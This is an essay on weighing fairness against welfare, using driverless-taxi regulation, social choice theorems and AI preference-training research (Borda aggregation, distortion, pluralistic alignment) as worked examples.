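Every inefficient practice kept on principle disadvantages someone. While Hesse kept automated shops closed on Sundays, some people without cars had nowhere to buy food that day. A benefits office that holds a hearing for every claimant has less money and time for its other work. Critics of such practices argue that anyone defending one should have to say who benefits from it.

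### A proof about unanimous losses

Kaplow and Shavell (2004), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, defend a theorem they published under the same title in 2001. The theorem is about rules for ranking policies that give weight to something besides how well each person fares. Many ordinary ideas of fairness do this, such as the idea that the punishment should fit the crime. Kaplow and Shavell prove that any such rule, if it meets a continuity condition, will in some situation rank an outcome above one that everybody prefers.

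Suppose a rule scores arrangements by adding up the welfare of two people, Carla and Dan, with a bonus of 5 for any arrangement that keeps human hearings. With hearings, Carla and Dan each have a welfare of 10, so the score is 25. Without hearings, the savings raise each of them to 12, so the score is 24. The rule ranks keeping the hearings higher, although both people would be better off without them.

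A smaller bonus doesn't solve the problem. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. If a rule gives weight to something besides welfare, it must score some pair of outcomes differently even though everyone fares equally well in both. Here, 10 each scores 25 with hearings and 20 without.
2. Take the lower-scoring outcome and give everyone slightly more of something they all want, such as money. Everyone now prefers it to the other outcome.
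3. By continuity, a small enough gift raises the score only slightly, so this outcome still scores lower.
4. The rule therefore ranks it below an outcome that everyone likes less.

With a bonus of 5, any gift worth less than 2.5 to each person will do, but with a bonus of 0.1, it must be worth less than 0.05 to each. Under this simple rule, the two people together can never lose more than the bonus, so somebody who gives hearings a little weight risks making both people only slightly worse off.

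Few real policies make everyone better off, and Kaplow and Shavell concede that the Pareto principle may not directly settle most real choices. But they argue that consistency requires anyone who accepts the principle to stop giving fairness any weight of its own, even when people's interests conflict.

### Four ways to answer it

Carla and Dan may care about hearings themselves. If the figure of 12 counts only money and time, and each would mind losing the hearings by 3, then each really ends up at 9. The total falls from 20 to 18, and a rule that looks only at welfare keeps the hearings without any bonus. Kaplow and Shavell would accept this, because they count all of a person's preferences, whatever their source. Howard Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, cites a remark by the economist Michael Hanemann that makes the same point. Economists who estimated the demand for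 fish in the days when Catholics ate it out of duty never proposed leaving the Catholics out. (Howard Chang is a law professor, not the philosopher Ruth Chang who defends parity.)

This answer probably justifies keeping many practices, but not for the reason that someone who believes in a right to a hearing would give. That person thinks the state owes Dan a hearing even if he no longer minds the machine.

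Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003), in a comment with the same title as the proof, object to the proof's scope. They accept the result for a single society with one set of preferences. But many theorists take "welfarism" to require also that every society combine welfare in the same way. One country might add up its citizens' welfare while another, because of its religious history, gives double weight to the welfare of the poor. Each would consider only welfare when choosing its own policies, and ruling out the difference between them requires further assumptions. Kaplow and Shavell reply that they agree but that the point is irrelevant to their purpose. They seem to be right in the case of hearings, since a person who values hearings for their own sake wants her own country to consider more than welfare.

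Howard Chang's own solution is more useful to a pluralist. He would give the Pareto principle priority over other principles, so that fairness matters only when people's preferences conflict. If removing the hearings raises both Carla and Dan to 12, the hearings should be removed. If it raises Carla to 14 but lowers Dan to 9, the bonus counts, and the hearings should stay because keeping them scores 25 and removing them scores 23. Under this rule, considering fairness never makes everybody worse off, but we can still use it to decide whose interests should give way.

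A crude version of this rule can rank arrangements in a circle. Imagine a third arrangement, also without hearings, that leaves Carla at 16 and Dan at 8.5, for a score of 24.5. It beats the arrangement with both at 12, which scores 24. Everyone prefers both at 12 to the hearings, but the hearings score 25 and so beat the third arrangement. Chang constructs two rules that avoid such circles and still rank every outcome, but rules like his have to give up continuity. For instance, if Carla would be at 14 without hearings, such a rule might favour keeping them if their removal left Dan a penny worse off, and removing them if it left him a penny better off. That is odd, but if unanimity has special authority, it should matter whether Dan is still among those who gain.

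Sen (1970) drew the opposite lesson from a similar conflict. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, he showed that respect for personal liberty can also conflict with unanimous preferences. In his example, as Howard Chang retells it, a prude and a lewd man have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would like to read it, but would enjoy the prude's discomfort even more. If each man may decide what he reads, then it is better for the lewd man to read the book than for nobody to, and better for nobody to read it than for the prude to. Yet both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man. These rankings form a circle, so no option is best, and Sen concluded that the Pareto principle is unacceptable as a universal rule.

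The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed letting the two men trade their rights. If both want the prude to read the book, they can agree to it. A benefits office could likewise let claimants waive a hearing in return for a faster decision. Most of the savings would come from people who didn't want a hearing anyway, and Dan could keep his. But the office might let the wait for hearings grow so long that nobody could realistically choose one.

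Sen's view is most convincing when the shared preference comes from something like spite. If Carla would give up her hearing only because she liked the thought of Dan losing his, and he felt the same about her, their agreement would be a poor reason for abolishing hearings. But they may just want their money sooner. A pluralist who kept the hearings anyway would have to tell them both to accept less for a principle that neither puts first. Sen grants that there is "something very central" in the idea that a community can't reject what all its members prefer.

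### The safety record of driverless taxis

A taxi driver is an apparent inefficiency wherever a car can drive itself, and researchers have measured some of the disadvantages of keeping the driver. Waymo, Google's sister company, runs driverless taxis in about 15 American cities.

The largest peer-reviewed comparison so far seems to be one that Kristofer Kusano and colleagues published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It compares crashes per mile over 56.7 million miles without a human driver with a benchmark for human drivers. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the study sorted crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. An earlier comparison by Kusano's team, over 7.1 million miles, found 80 per cent fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55 per cent fewer crashes reported to the police. It corrected for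 the type of vehicle and road, and for minor crashes that people never report.

Insurance claims give a partial check, because they don't depend on the same crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for drivers in general and 90 per cent lower than for people driving recent cars with modern safety aids, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

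These reductions are large, and two methods support the same conclusion. But Kusano and several of his co-authors work for Waymo, and none of the four cities has winters like Boston's. The benchmarks also describe drivers in general, including drunk ones, while a robotaxi often replaces a professional driver who may be safer than average.

The published comparisons can't yet establish much about deaths, because fatal crashes are rare. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have less than one in 56.7 million miles. Waymo passed 200 million miles in February 2026, but human drivers would be expected to have only two or three fatal crashes over that distance.

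These comparisons of crash rates also leave out harm that involves no crash, such as harm to a patient whose ambulance is delayed by a driverless car. KPBS's *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (2026) reports that the federal road safety regulator wrote to operators in July 2026 about a pattern of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency crews.

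### Why Boston and New York have kept them out

Massachusetts has no law allowing driverless cars, and Waymo says it needs one before it can carry passengers in Boston. In CBS News' *Waymo wants Massachusetts to legalize driverless cars*, Boston's chief of streets calls the city's roads complex, congested and chaotic. A city councillor also cites double parking, constant roadworks and snow banks. These objections are about how well the cars would drive, and Waymo could answer them by testing in Boston with a person at the wheel.

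Other objections concern jobs. Boston councillors wanted to keep driverless cars out unless they proved safe for the workforce as well as on the road, according to BGR's *Waymo Wants To Deploy In This State*. If "safe for the workforce" means that no driver loses work, driverless taxis are unlikely to meet the condition. In spring 2026 the Massachusetts governor's office dropped a provision that would have legalised the cars, after opposition from a union representing more than 70,000 ride-hailing drivers (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, citing the Boston Globe).

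New York City let Waymo test eight cars with human operators behind the wheel from July 2025. The permits lapsed on 31 March 2026 with no reported crashes, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Stopped Testing Robotaxis In New York City, So What Now?* Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed allowing small commercial fleets elsewhere in the state but dropped the plan a month later. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said the company would find a city government committed to its workers, including taxi drivers. Khalifeh (2026), in *Autonomous Tesla Cybercabs hit the streets of New York City*, reports that Tesla has since tested its own robotaxis in the city, with a driver who can take over at any time.

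The Transport Workers Union also argues that drivers do more than drive. In 2024 a New York bus driver carried a toddler out of the road and used his bus to block traffic. Such rescues are rare, but they are a benefit that crash rates don't include.

Autonomous cars could benefit disabled people. At a hearing in October 2026 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city's disability access officer, Rachel Tanenhaus, called them "a key to independence" for people who can't drive. Boston 25 News' *Rideshare union speaks out against autonomous vehicles in Cambridge* (2026) reports that human drivers sometimes discriminate against disabled passengers.

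### What a year's delay might cost

A rough estimate of the injuries is the miles the driverless fleet would have covered in a year, times human drivers' rate of injury crashes, times the share of those crashes that the driverless cars avoid.

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* gives a national rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. Suppose three in ten of these injure somebody, which makes 0.63 injury crashes per million miles. Suppose also that a city would have 1,000 driverless taxis, each covering 50,000 miles a year, or 50 million miles in all. Human drivers would have about 31 injury crashes over that distance. If driverless cars have 80 per cent fewer, delaying the taxis by a year would mean about 25 more injury crashes.

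| Change to one assumption | Injury crashes avoided in the year |
|---|---|
| None | 25 |
| Driverless cars have 50 per cent fewer injury crashes, not 80 | 16 |
| Fleet drives 10 million miles, not 50 million | 5 |
| Only half the miles replace human driving | 9 |
| Human crash rate in the city is twice the national rate | 50 |

The safety figure changes the result less than the other figures do, though it gets most of the attention in public argument. The result depends more on what passengers would otherwise have done. If half the miles replace trips by subway or on foot, or trips that nobody would have made, the fleet prevents about 16 injury crashes and causes about 6, assuming those trips would have been free of crashes. If fewer than a fifth of the miles replaced human driving, the fleet would add to injuries. This matters more in New York than in Phoenix because New York has a large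 subway.

The human crash rate in this example is probably too low. National figures include motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile than on city streets. Most crashes also involve more than one vehicle, so crashes per mile understate how often a given car is in one.

The harm from a delay can also exceed the first year's figure. Suppose the fleet would have driven 10 million miles in its first year, 50 million in its second and 200 million in every year after that. Starting a year late loses 10 million miles in the first year, 40 million in the second and 150 million in the third. The total is 200 million, as much as the full-sized fleet drives in a year, and on the original assumptions that means about 100 more injury crashes. But if Waymo has a limited number of cars and sends Boston's to another city, they may prevent injuries there instead. And if the cars aren't ready for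 snow, waiting until they are does Boston little harm and may prevent some crashes.

Saswat Panigrahi, Waymo's chief product officer, has said that "the safety case alone is sufficient", because Americans shouldn't accept something that kills 40,000 people a year. At the national death rate, 1,000 robotaxis in one city would save only about one life every two years. That is still worth a great deal, and anyone who wants to delay the cars to protect drivers' jobs should have to say that the jobs are worth more. But a councillor who says so isn't obviously unreasonable if a thousand drivers would lose their livelihoods.

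### When values protect incumbents

*New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) attributes the company's failure in the city mainly to the taxi lobby. More broadly, critics of apparent inefficiencies suspect that people who talk about community, dignity or safety are often protecting their income, and that talk of plural values makes this easy because nobody can prove that a value deserves less weight.

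Even when everyone is honest, organised groups have an advantage. Massachusetts drivers know what they might lose, and they vote. Mark Fagan, a transport consultant who teaches at Harvard, told the Globe that unions are "a pretty substantial voting bloc". The people who would be injured in the example's 25 or so crashes can't organise, because they don't yet know who they are. A council that responds to the people who come before it will therefore tend to keep too many old practices.

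Homeowners who oppose new flats, for example, often cite neighbourhood character, but a housing shortage also raises the price of their homes. One way to test the claim is to offer them the character without the financial advantage. If a builder proposes four flats inside a building that looks just like the large house next door, an owner who cares about how the street looks has little reason to object. An owner who still objects must have another reason, perhaps parking or quiet, and can say so.

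A similar test works for taxis. On 1 October 2026 the Minneapolis city council voted 7 to 6 to require a licensed driver behind the wheel of every robotaxi. The mayor vetoed the ordinance, and the council failed to override him two weeks later, as FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* reports. If safety were the only aim, the council could let a company remove the driver once its cars had a good enough record on local roads, including in winter. A supporter who rejected that offer would be defending jobs. One supporter, Robin Wonsley, said openly that the ordinance was about both public safety and "protecting immigrant workers from losing their jobs", according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council votes to pass "human monitor" ordinance for driverless rideshares*.

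Openly defending a livelihood isn't a misuse of values. Lost income is a loss of welfare, and even Kaplow and Shavell would count it. Critics do better to ask how long the protection should last. In a letter reported in Mass Transit's *MN*, Birch Hansen, a resident of neighbouring St. Paul, compared blocking Waymo to keeping lift operators after lifts could run automatically. Few people would want the operators back, but the comparison is a stronger argument against permanent protection than against a few years of protection while drivers retrain or retire.

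Drivers' unions complain that robotaxis block ambulances, and they have an interest in making that complaint. But the federal regulator, which doesn't compete for fares, reported the same pattern, so the complaint deserves a serious answer from Waymo. Waymo also has an interest in how the crash studies and the hearings turn out, and critics of incumbents should be as suspicious of newcomers as they are of incumbents.

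Offering compensation is a more direct test of why drivers object. A charge of 50 cents a mile on the 50 million miles in the example would raise $25 million a year, or $25,000 for each of 1,000 displaced drivers. That would be far below a full wage, but if the money reached the drivers, the city could have the safer cars and still give drivers some protection. Drivers who only want to protect their income should be willing to negotiate the amount. Those who refuse any amount may believe that passengers need a human driver, and the city should judge that claim by asking passengers.

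## Adding up many people's preferences into one target

If a city asks passengers whether they need a human driver, their answers will differ, but the city will still have to make one decision. People who build a machine to serve a whole society face the same problem, because they have to give it one target and the people it serves want different things. A neutral formula for combining those preferences would solve the problem, and economists have looked for one for decades, but their best-known results mostly show what such a formula can't do.

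### A vote that goes round in a circle

Suppose a care home can use full automation, a mixture of machines and staff, or human carers only. The three members of its board rank the options as follows:

| Board member | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasurer | Full automation | Mixed | Human-only |
| Nurse | Mixed | Human-only | Full automation |
| Resident's son | Human-only | Full automation | Mixed |

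The treasurer wants to save money. The nurse thinks machines are useful for lifting people but dangerous on their own. The son wants people to look after his father, but if he can't have that, he would rather hold one company responsible for everything than watch staff and suppliers blame each other.

Two of the three members prefer full automation to mixed care, two prefer mixed care to human-only care, and two prefer human-only care to full automation. Each member's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so every option loses to another. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

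The board could vote between two of the options and then between the winner and the third. But whichever option is left out of the first vote will win the second, so whoever sets the agenda decides the result.

### Arrow's theorem

The American economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether a cleverer rule could avoid this problem. His theorem, first published in the early 1950s, applies to any group of two or more people choosing among at least three options. In its usual form it lists five conditions:

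- **Any rankings:** the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **A consistent result:** it always produces one complete ranking for the group, without circles.
- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers A to B, the group's ranking puts A above B.
- **Independence:** the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two, and not on what they think of C.
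- **No dictator:** there is no single person whose preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five. Majority voting on pairs fails the second condition, as the board found. Rules that give points for first and second place fail independence.

Some votes avoid the problem the theorem describes. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority preferences don't go in a circle if everyone arranges the options along the same line and likes them less the further they are from a favourite. The treasurer's and the nurse's rankings both fit a line from most to least automated, but the son's doesn't, because he puts mixed care, the middle option, last. If the home found one firm that would take responsibility for both the machines and the staff, he might move mixed care up to second place, and it would then beat both alternatives.

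A pluralist might instead give up the demand for a complete ranking. A rule that ranks A above B only when everyone prefers A to B meets Arrow's other conditions, and it leaves options unranked where people disagree. The board disagrees about every pair, so this rule leaves all three options unranked and doesn't help the board choose.

Arrow's rules also use too little information to take account of whether the nurse only slightly prefers mixed care while the son is desperate to avoid it. Including strength of preference can avoid the impossibility, but only if somebody can compare how strongly different people feel. Amartya Sen showed that the impossibility remains if each person's strength of preference is measured separately, with no comparison between people.

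### Three groups and three rules

Suppose, then, that somebody can make these comparisons, and estimates how well three groups of equal size would fare on a common scale:

| Arrangement | Taxpayers | Able residents | Residents with dementia | Sum | Product | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 12 | 9 | 1 | **22** | 108 | 1 |
| Mixed | 9 | 6 | 4 | 19 | **216** | 4 |
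| Human-only | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 | **5** |

Full automation ranks highest under a social welfare function that adds the figures. Mixed care ranks highest under one that multiplies them, because a very low figure for one group greatly lowers the product. Human-only care ranks highest under a rule that considers only the worst-off group. People could therefore agree about every fact in the table and still choose different options because they apply different rules.

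The result under each rule also depends on how welfare is measured. If a researcher decides she has understated what care means to residents with dementia and multiplies their figures by ten, the sum switches to human-only care. The worst-off rule switches to full automation, because those residents are no longer the worst off. The product still favours mixed care, because every option's product rises tenfold. But the product depends on where the scale starts. If she instead adds 10 to every figure in the original table, the products become 4,598, 4,256 and 3,375, and full automation wins.

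### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi offered a reason to combine preferences by adding them. He assumed that each person chooses consistently among gambles, as the standard theory of rational choice under risk requires, that society does the same, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone in it is. From these assumptions, he proved that society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

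The theorem leaves the weights open, so it isn't a full proof of utilitarianism, though it looks like one. Suppose the figures in the table are the kind of utilities Harsanyi had in mind, and taxpayers and able residents each have a weight of 1. Full automation then has the highest weighted total if residents with dementia have a weight below 2, mixed care does if their weight is between 2 and 5, and human-only care does if it is above 5. All three arrangements are consistent with the theorem.

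Giving everyone a weight of 1 isn't neutral, because utilities of this kind have no natural unit. If an economist records one person's utility on a scale of 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, she has to divide that person's weight by 100 to keep society's ranking the same. Harsanyi separately argued for equal weights on the grounds that someone with an equal chance of becoming any member of society would choose the highest average utility. But this person must already know how life as a taxpayer compares with life as a resident with dementia.

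Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a deeper objection. A utility in Harsanyi's theorem is a number that describes how a person gambles, and it needn't measure how well her life goes. Suppose she is indifferent between a welfare of 3 for certain and a coin toss between 1 and 9. The toss averages 5, so she will give up as much as 2 units of average welfare to avoid the risk. Her utility can then be the logarithm of her welfare, because log 3 is halfway between log 1 and log 9. If everyone gambles like this and has equal weight, Harsanyi's theorem implies that society should add up the logarithms. Adding logarithms always gives the same ranking as multiplying the original numbers. So if the table records welfare, the argument for adding favours mixed care, as the product rule does.

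Harsanyi's defenders can reply that choices under risk are the best evidence of how much things matter to people. That may be true, but it is a further assumption that the proof doesn't establish.

A pluralist also has reason to question the assumption about society's own gambles. Suppose the home has one place left and two applicants who need it equally, one of whom is the manager's aunt. By Harsanyi's sum, tossing a coin is no better than giving the aunt the place. The economist Peter Diamond made this kind of objection in 1967, and most people would probably agree with him that the coin is fairer.

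### A tax planner with two possible targets

In *The AI Economist* (2022), Zheng, Trott and colleagues gave an AI planner a social target and trained it to set income taxes in a small artificial economy. The simulated workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins, and some earn more than others from the same work. At the start of each of ten tax years, the planner sets a rate for each income bracket, and the workers share the revenue equally. Like the planner, the workers are neural networks. They learn how to respond to the taxes while the planner learns from their responses.

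The planner needed a social welfare function, and the researchers tried two. The first averaged the workers' utilities, giving more weight to low-income workers, so the researchers had to choose the weights that Harsanyi left open. The second multiplied equality by productivity, so halving equality cancels out doubling productivity.

Multiplying equality by productivity is different from multiplying the groups' figures together. Suppose the numbers in the care table were incomes, and equality ran from 0, when one group has everything, to 1, when all have the same. Equality based on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, would be 0.5 under full automation, 0.74 under mixed care and 1 under human-only care. Multiplying these values by total income gives scores of 11, 14 and 15, so human-only care scores highest.

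The AI planner was compared mainly with a tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which is optimal in a simple economy where each worker makes a single decision. In that economy the planner arrived at almost the same taxes. The study's 2021 preprint reports that, in the more complicated economy with four workers, the planner beat the Saez taxes by over 8 per cent on the utility target and over 12 per cent on equality times productivity. With ten workers the gains were about 2 and 8.6 per cent. The planner achieved this even though high earners learned to reduce their tax by moving income between years.

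The rankings of the older tax systems are more relevant to a pluralist. The Saez taxes always did better than a simplified version of American federal taxes on the utility target, but the American taxes often did better on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers. A legislator using the simulation to decide between these two systems would therefore have to choose a target first.

Zheng and colleagues rightly say that their results, which come from a simulated economy of ten house-builders, aren't ready for use in real policy. Later projects have used language models as planners. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that its planner achieved the best outcome of four tax systems, including Saez's, while the planner in *LLM Economist* (2025) reached about the same welfare as Saez's taxes. Even with a better planner, someone still has to choose the target. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning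 For Economics* (2026) notes that the AI Economist's welfare ranking depends on the social welfare function, and on people not responding in ways that the simulation leaves out. Real taxpayers can, for example, emigrate or vote the government out.

### A rule trained to win votes

A designer who doesn't want to choose a welfare function could let people vote. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried this in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), using an investment game for four players. The game has ten rounds. One player always receives 10 coins a round, and the other three receive the same amount as each other, which is less than 10 in most games. In each round, players decide how many of their coins to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule then divides it between them.

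Suppose the rich player contributes 5 of her 10 coins, and the others each contribute both of their 2. The 11 coins grow to 17.6. Three familiar ideas of fairness would divide them like this:

| Rule | Rich player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian: in proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

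The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. They then had an AI design a rule to win as many of these simulated votes as possible, tested the rule on new people, and used the results to improve it. Each person in the main tests played under two rules and voted for one of them. The more votes a rule got, the more likely the group was to play a final paid block of rounds under it.

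According to the preprint, the AI's rule won 66.2 per cent of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8 per cent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian rule. In the most unequal games, it had no reliable lead over the liberal egalitarian rule. Like that rule, the AI's rule rewarded people for the fraction of their coins they contributed, but it paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. The researchers also trained 61 former players to divide the fund and paid them for each vote they won. Of the new players who tried both the AI's rule and a trained player's choices, 63.3 per cent preferred the AI's rule.

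These are good results for a machine that started without a theory of fairness. But majority voting is itself a way of combining preferences, and the three poorer players can always outvote the rich one. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger of a "tyranny of the majority". They suggest adding protection for minorities to the target, but somebody would then have to decide which minorities to protect, and how much.

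The rich player had some protection in this game because the other players needed their contributions. When the researchers trained another AI with simulated players who cared only about their own returns, it learned to neglect the rich player in unequal games. Rich players then stopped contributing, and the poorer ones suffered too. Real players preferred the original rule, by 57.2 per cent. Residents with dementia lack this protection because they have no contribution to withhold. In the care table, two of the three groups prefer full automation to each alternative, so a machine that maximised votes would choose it and leave the third group with a welfare of 1.

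A later experiment suggests that players may care about more than their payout. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour on a common pool resource problem*, had an AI share out a resource that lasted only if players gave some of it back. The AI was more generous when the resource was plentiful, and temporarily gave less to people who kept too much. The researchers studied its behaviour and wrote a simpler rule that they could explain, which performed about as well and was more popular. Perhaps players liked being able to understand the rule, and a target based only on the size of the surplus would miss that. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) covers the harder case in which people share only with their neighbours in a network.

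### Preference training as an election

The designers of the tax planner and the investment game had to state their targets. Preference training also combines many people's wishes, but a company can use it without stating the rule for combining them. People compare two of a language model's answers and pick the better one. The company trains a second program on these choices to give higher scores to the answers people tend to prefer. It then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. The scoring program usually has no information about who made each comparison, so it treats the choices of thousands of people as if they came from one rather inconsistent person.

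*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that if the comparisons cover all pairs of answers evenly, the scores from this procedure rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating another answer. With three answers, this gives the same ranking as awarding an answer two points each time someone ranks it first and one point each time someone ranks it second.

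Suppose 100 people compare three answers to a medical question: a blunt one, a cautious one and a refusal to help. Of these people, 55 rank the blunt answer first, the cautious one second and the refusal last. The other 45 rank the cautious answer first, the refusal second and the blunt answer last.

| Answer | Points from the 55 (X, Y, Z) | Points from the 45 (Y, Z, X) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
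| X, blunt | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Y, cautious | 55 | 90 | **145** |
| Z, refusal | 0 | 45 | 45 |

Preference training would favour Y, even though X would win a majority vote against either Y or Z.

Including the refusal changes the winner, even though the refusal itself has no chance of winning. If the company had shown people only X and Y, X would have won by 55 to 45. This violates Arrow's independence condition, so whoever chooses which answers to compare can affect which one wins.

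The 55 could also change the result by lying. If they claimed to prefer the refusal to the cautious answer, X would get 110 points, Z 100 and Y 90. Annotators paid by the hour have little reason to do this, but people who care about a political topic might.

Whether Y is the wrong choice depends on how strongly people feel, which their rankings don't show. If the 55 value X at 10 and Y at 9, while the 45 value Y at 10 and X at 0, Y averages 9.45 and X only 5.5. If the 55 value X at 10 and Y at 1, while the 45 value Y at 10 and X at 8, X averages 9.1 and Y only 5.05. Each person makes the same choice in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons don't always contain enough information to rank answers by average utility.

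They also give the example of a company that trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom are well off. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American scheme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. If 80 per cent of customers each lose 1 point of welfare from the mild annoyance of reading about the grant and the rest each gain 20, mentioning it would raise average welfare by 3.2 points, but four out of five comparisons would favour leaving it out.

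Preference training does rank answers by average utility if people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every answer. This may be roughly true when people judge which summary reads better. It is much less likely when an answer matters enormously to one group and hardly at all to another, as with the grant.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each answer a range of scores instead of one, which can expose disagreement that a single score hides. They tested this on comparisons in which some people judged how helpful the answers were and others judged how harmless. When they trained the scoring program on only one kind of judgement, the answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores in one case and 77 per cent in the other. When they combined the two kinds without labelling which was which, the figure fell to 53 per cent, a sign that the judges had used different standards.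 A company that finds such disagreement still has to decide which standard should prevail, or whether to ask the user.

### How far training can fall short

Even a company that aims to maximise average welfare may fall far short. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this shortfall as "distortion", the highest average utility a model could achieve divided by the average utility it achieves after training. A distortion of 2 means people get half the possible benefit. The results concern worst cases, so they show what a method can guarantee rather than how today's chatbots perform.

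The size of the guarantee depends on a number, β, that describes how reliably people pick the answer they like better. Each person values every answer between 0 and 1. At a β of 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first about 99.3 per cent of the time. If each person makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

β/2 × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

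which is about 2.5 when β is 5. In the worst case, then, even the best method achieves only about 40 per cent of the possible average.

Pooled comparisons can understate how much an answer matters to the people who need it, because a strong preference can't do more than make someone's choice certain. Suppose just under a fifth of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The first group nearly always picks A. The second group picks against it only 62 per cent of the time, because the difference hardly matters to them. As a result, every answer, including A, wins half of its comparisons. A company looking at the pooled results would see a tie, even though A gives an average utility of 0.20 and the others give 0.08.

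Standard preference training can do worse than this limit. If there is no limit on how far training can move the model, its distortion at a β of 5 is at most about 6.4. In practice companies keep the model fairly close to its starting point so that it doesn't lose other abilities, and the worst-case distortion then grows exponentially with β. The problem arises when people mostly compare answers that the model rarely gives. For example, nearly all the comparisons might involve C, a popular answer that the model will almost never be able to produce. The data then shows how A and B each do against C, but very little about how A does against B, which is the comparison that matters for the model's output. Training can then make the model favour B, which a tiny minority loves, over A, which would do far more good on average.

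Gölz and colleagues find that an alternative called Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee with or without the constraint. It looks for an answer, or a random mixture of answers, that wins at least half the time on average against any other answer the model could give. Under this method, the care home's board would choose each arrangement with a probability of one third, and the model would always give the blunt answer, X, to the medical question.

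The same 100 people get a cautious chatbot from standard training and a blunt one from Nash learning. Nash learning has the better guarantee, but it isn't better in every case. If the 45 value the blunt answer at 0 and the 55 would have been almost as happy with the cautious one, standard training makes the better choice.

The same problem affects rankings of the models themselves. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, uses the same statistical method to score models from users' comparisons, so the top model may not be the one that helps people most on average. A high average can also hide poor results for a group, such as the residents with dementia in the care table. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) extends the idea of distortion to groups.

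### Models that represent more than one view

Comparisons record which answer people prefer but not why, so a better way of adding them up can't recover the reasons. One person may reject an answer about care robots because she thinks they will injure somebody, and another because he finds them creepy, but their votes look identical in the data. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Stack Alignment* that preference orderings mix values with impulses, addiction and social pressure, and contain no reasons that people could debate. They propose replacing these orderings with structured descriptions of what people value and why, though they admit that this approach is still mostly theoretical. Companies also give their models written rules, which can state reasons.

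Another response is to stop looking for a single best answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, describes three kinds of pluralistic model. Suppose someone asks whether a care home should replace its night staff with machines.

- An **Overton pluralistic** model gives the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that people will accept in public debate. It might set out the treasurer's, the nurse's and the son's views together.
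- A **steerable** model answers from a particular perspective when asked. The nurses' union could have it argue as a nurse would.
- A **distributional** model gives different answers in the same proportions as some population. If 55 per cent of the town favoured the machines, it would favour them in about 55 of every 100 replies.

Engineers have made progress with the first kind. An earlier system combined a general model with several models of particular communities, and needed another model to summarise their outputs. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train one small model to present several perspectives by itself.

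For a user who wants to think a question through, any of these is probably better than the winner of a hidden election. But each still requires somebody to decide which views are reasonable, which perspectives the model will adopt, or whether the relevant population is the town, the residents or the whole country. The home also can't settle what to do about its night staff from a list of views alone. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) accepts the case against training on a single target but argues that developers should first set a minimum of non-negotiable aims. It concedes that this would rule out a vast range of people's actual preferences.

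In June 2026, *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) made the more basic criticism that a model can give many answers without changing how the question is framed. Before anyone compares the answers, a designer has already decided what the categories are, what counts as evidence and how to combine the judgements. Mushkani uses the term "ontological flattening" for cases where a system fixes the meaning of a disputed idea in this way, hides the disagreement, and gives the people affected no way to challenge it.

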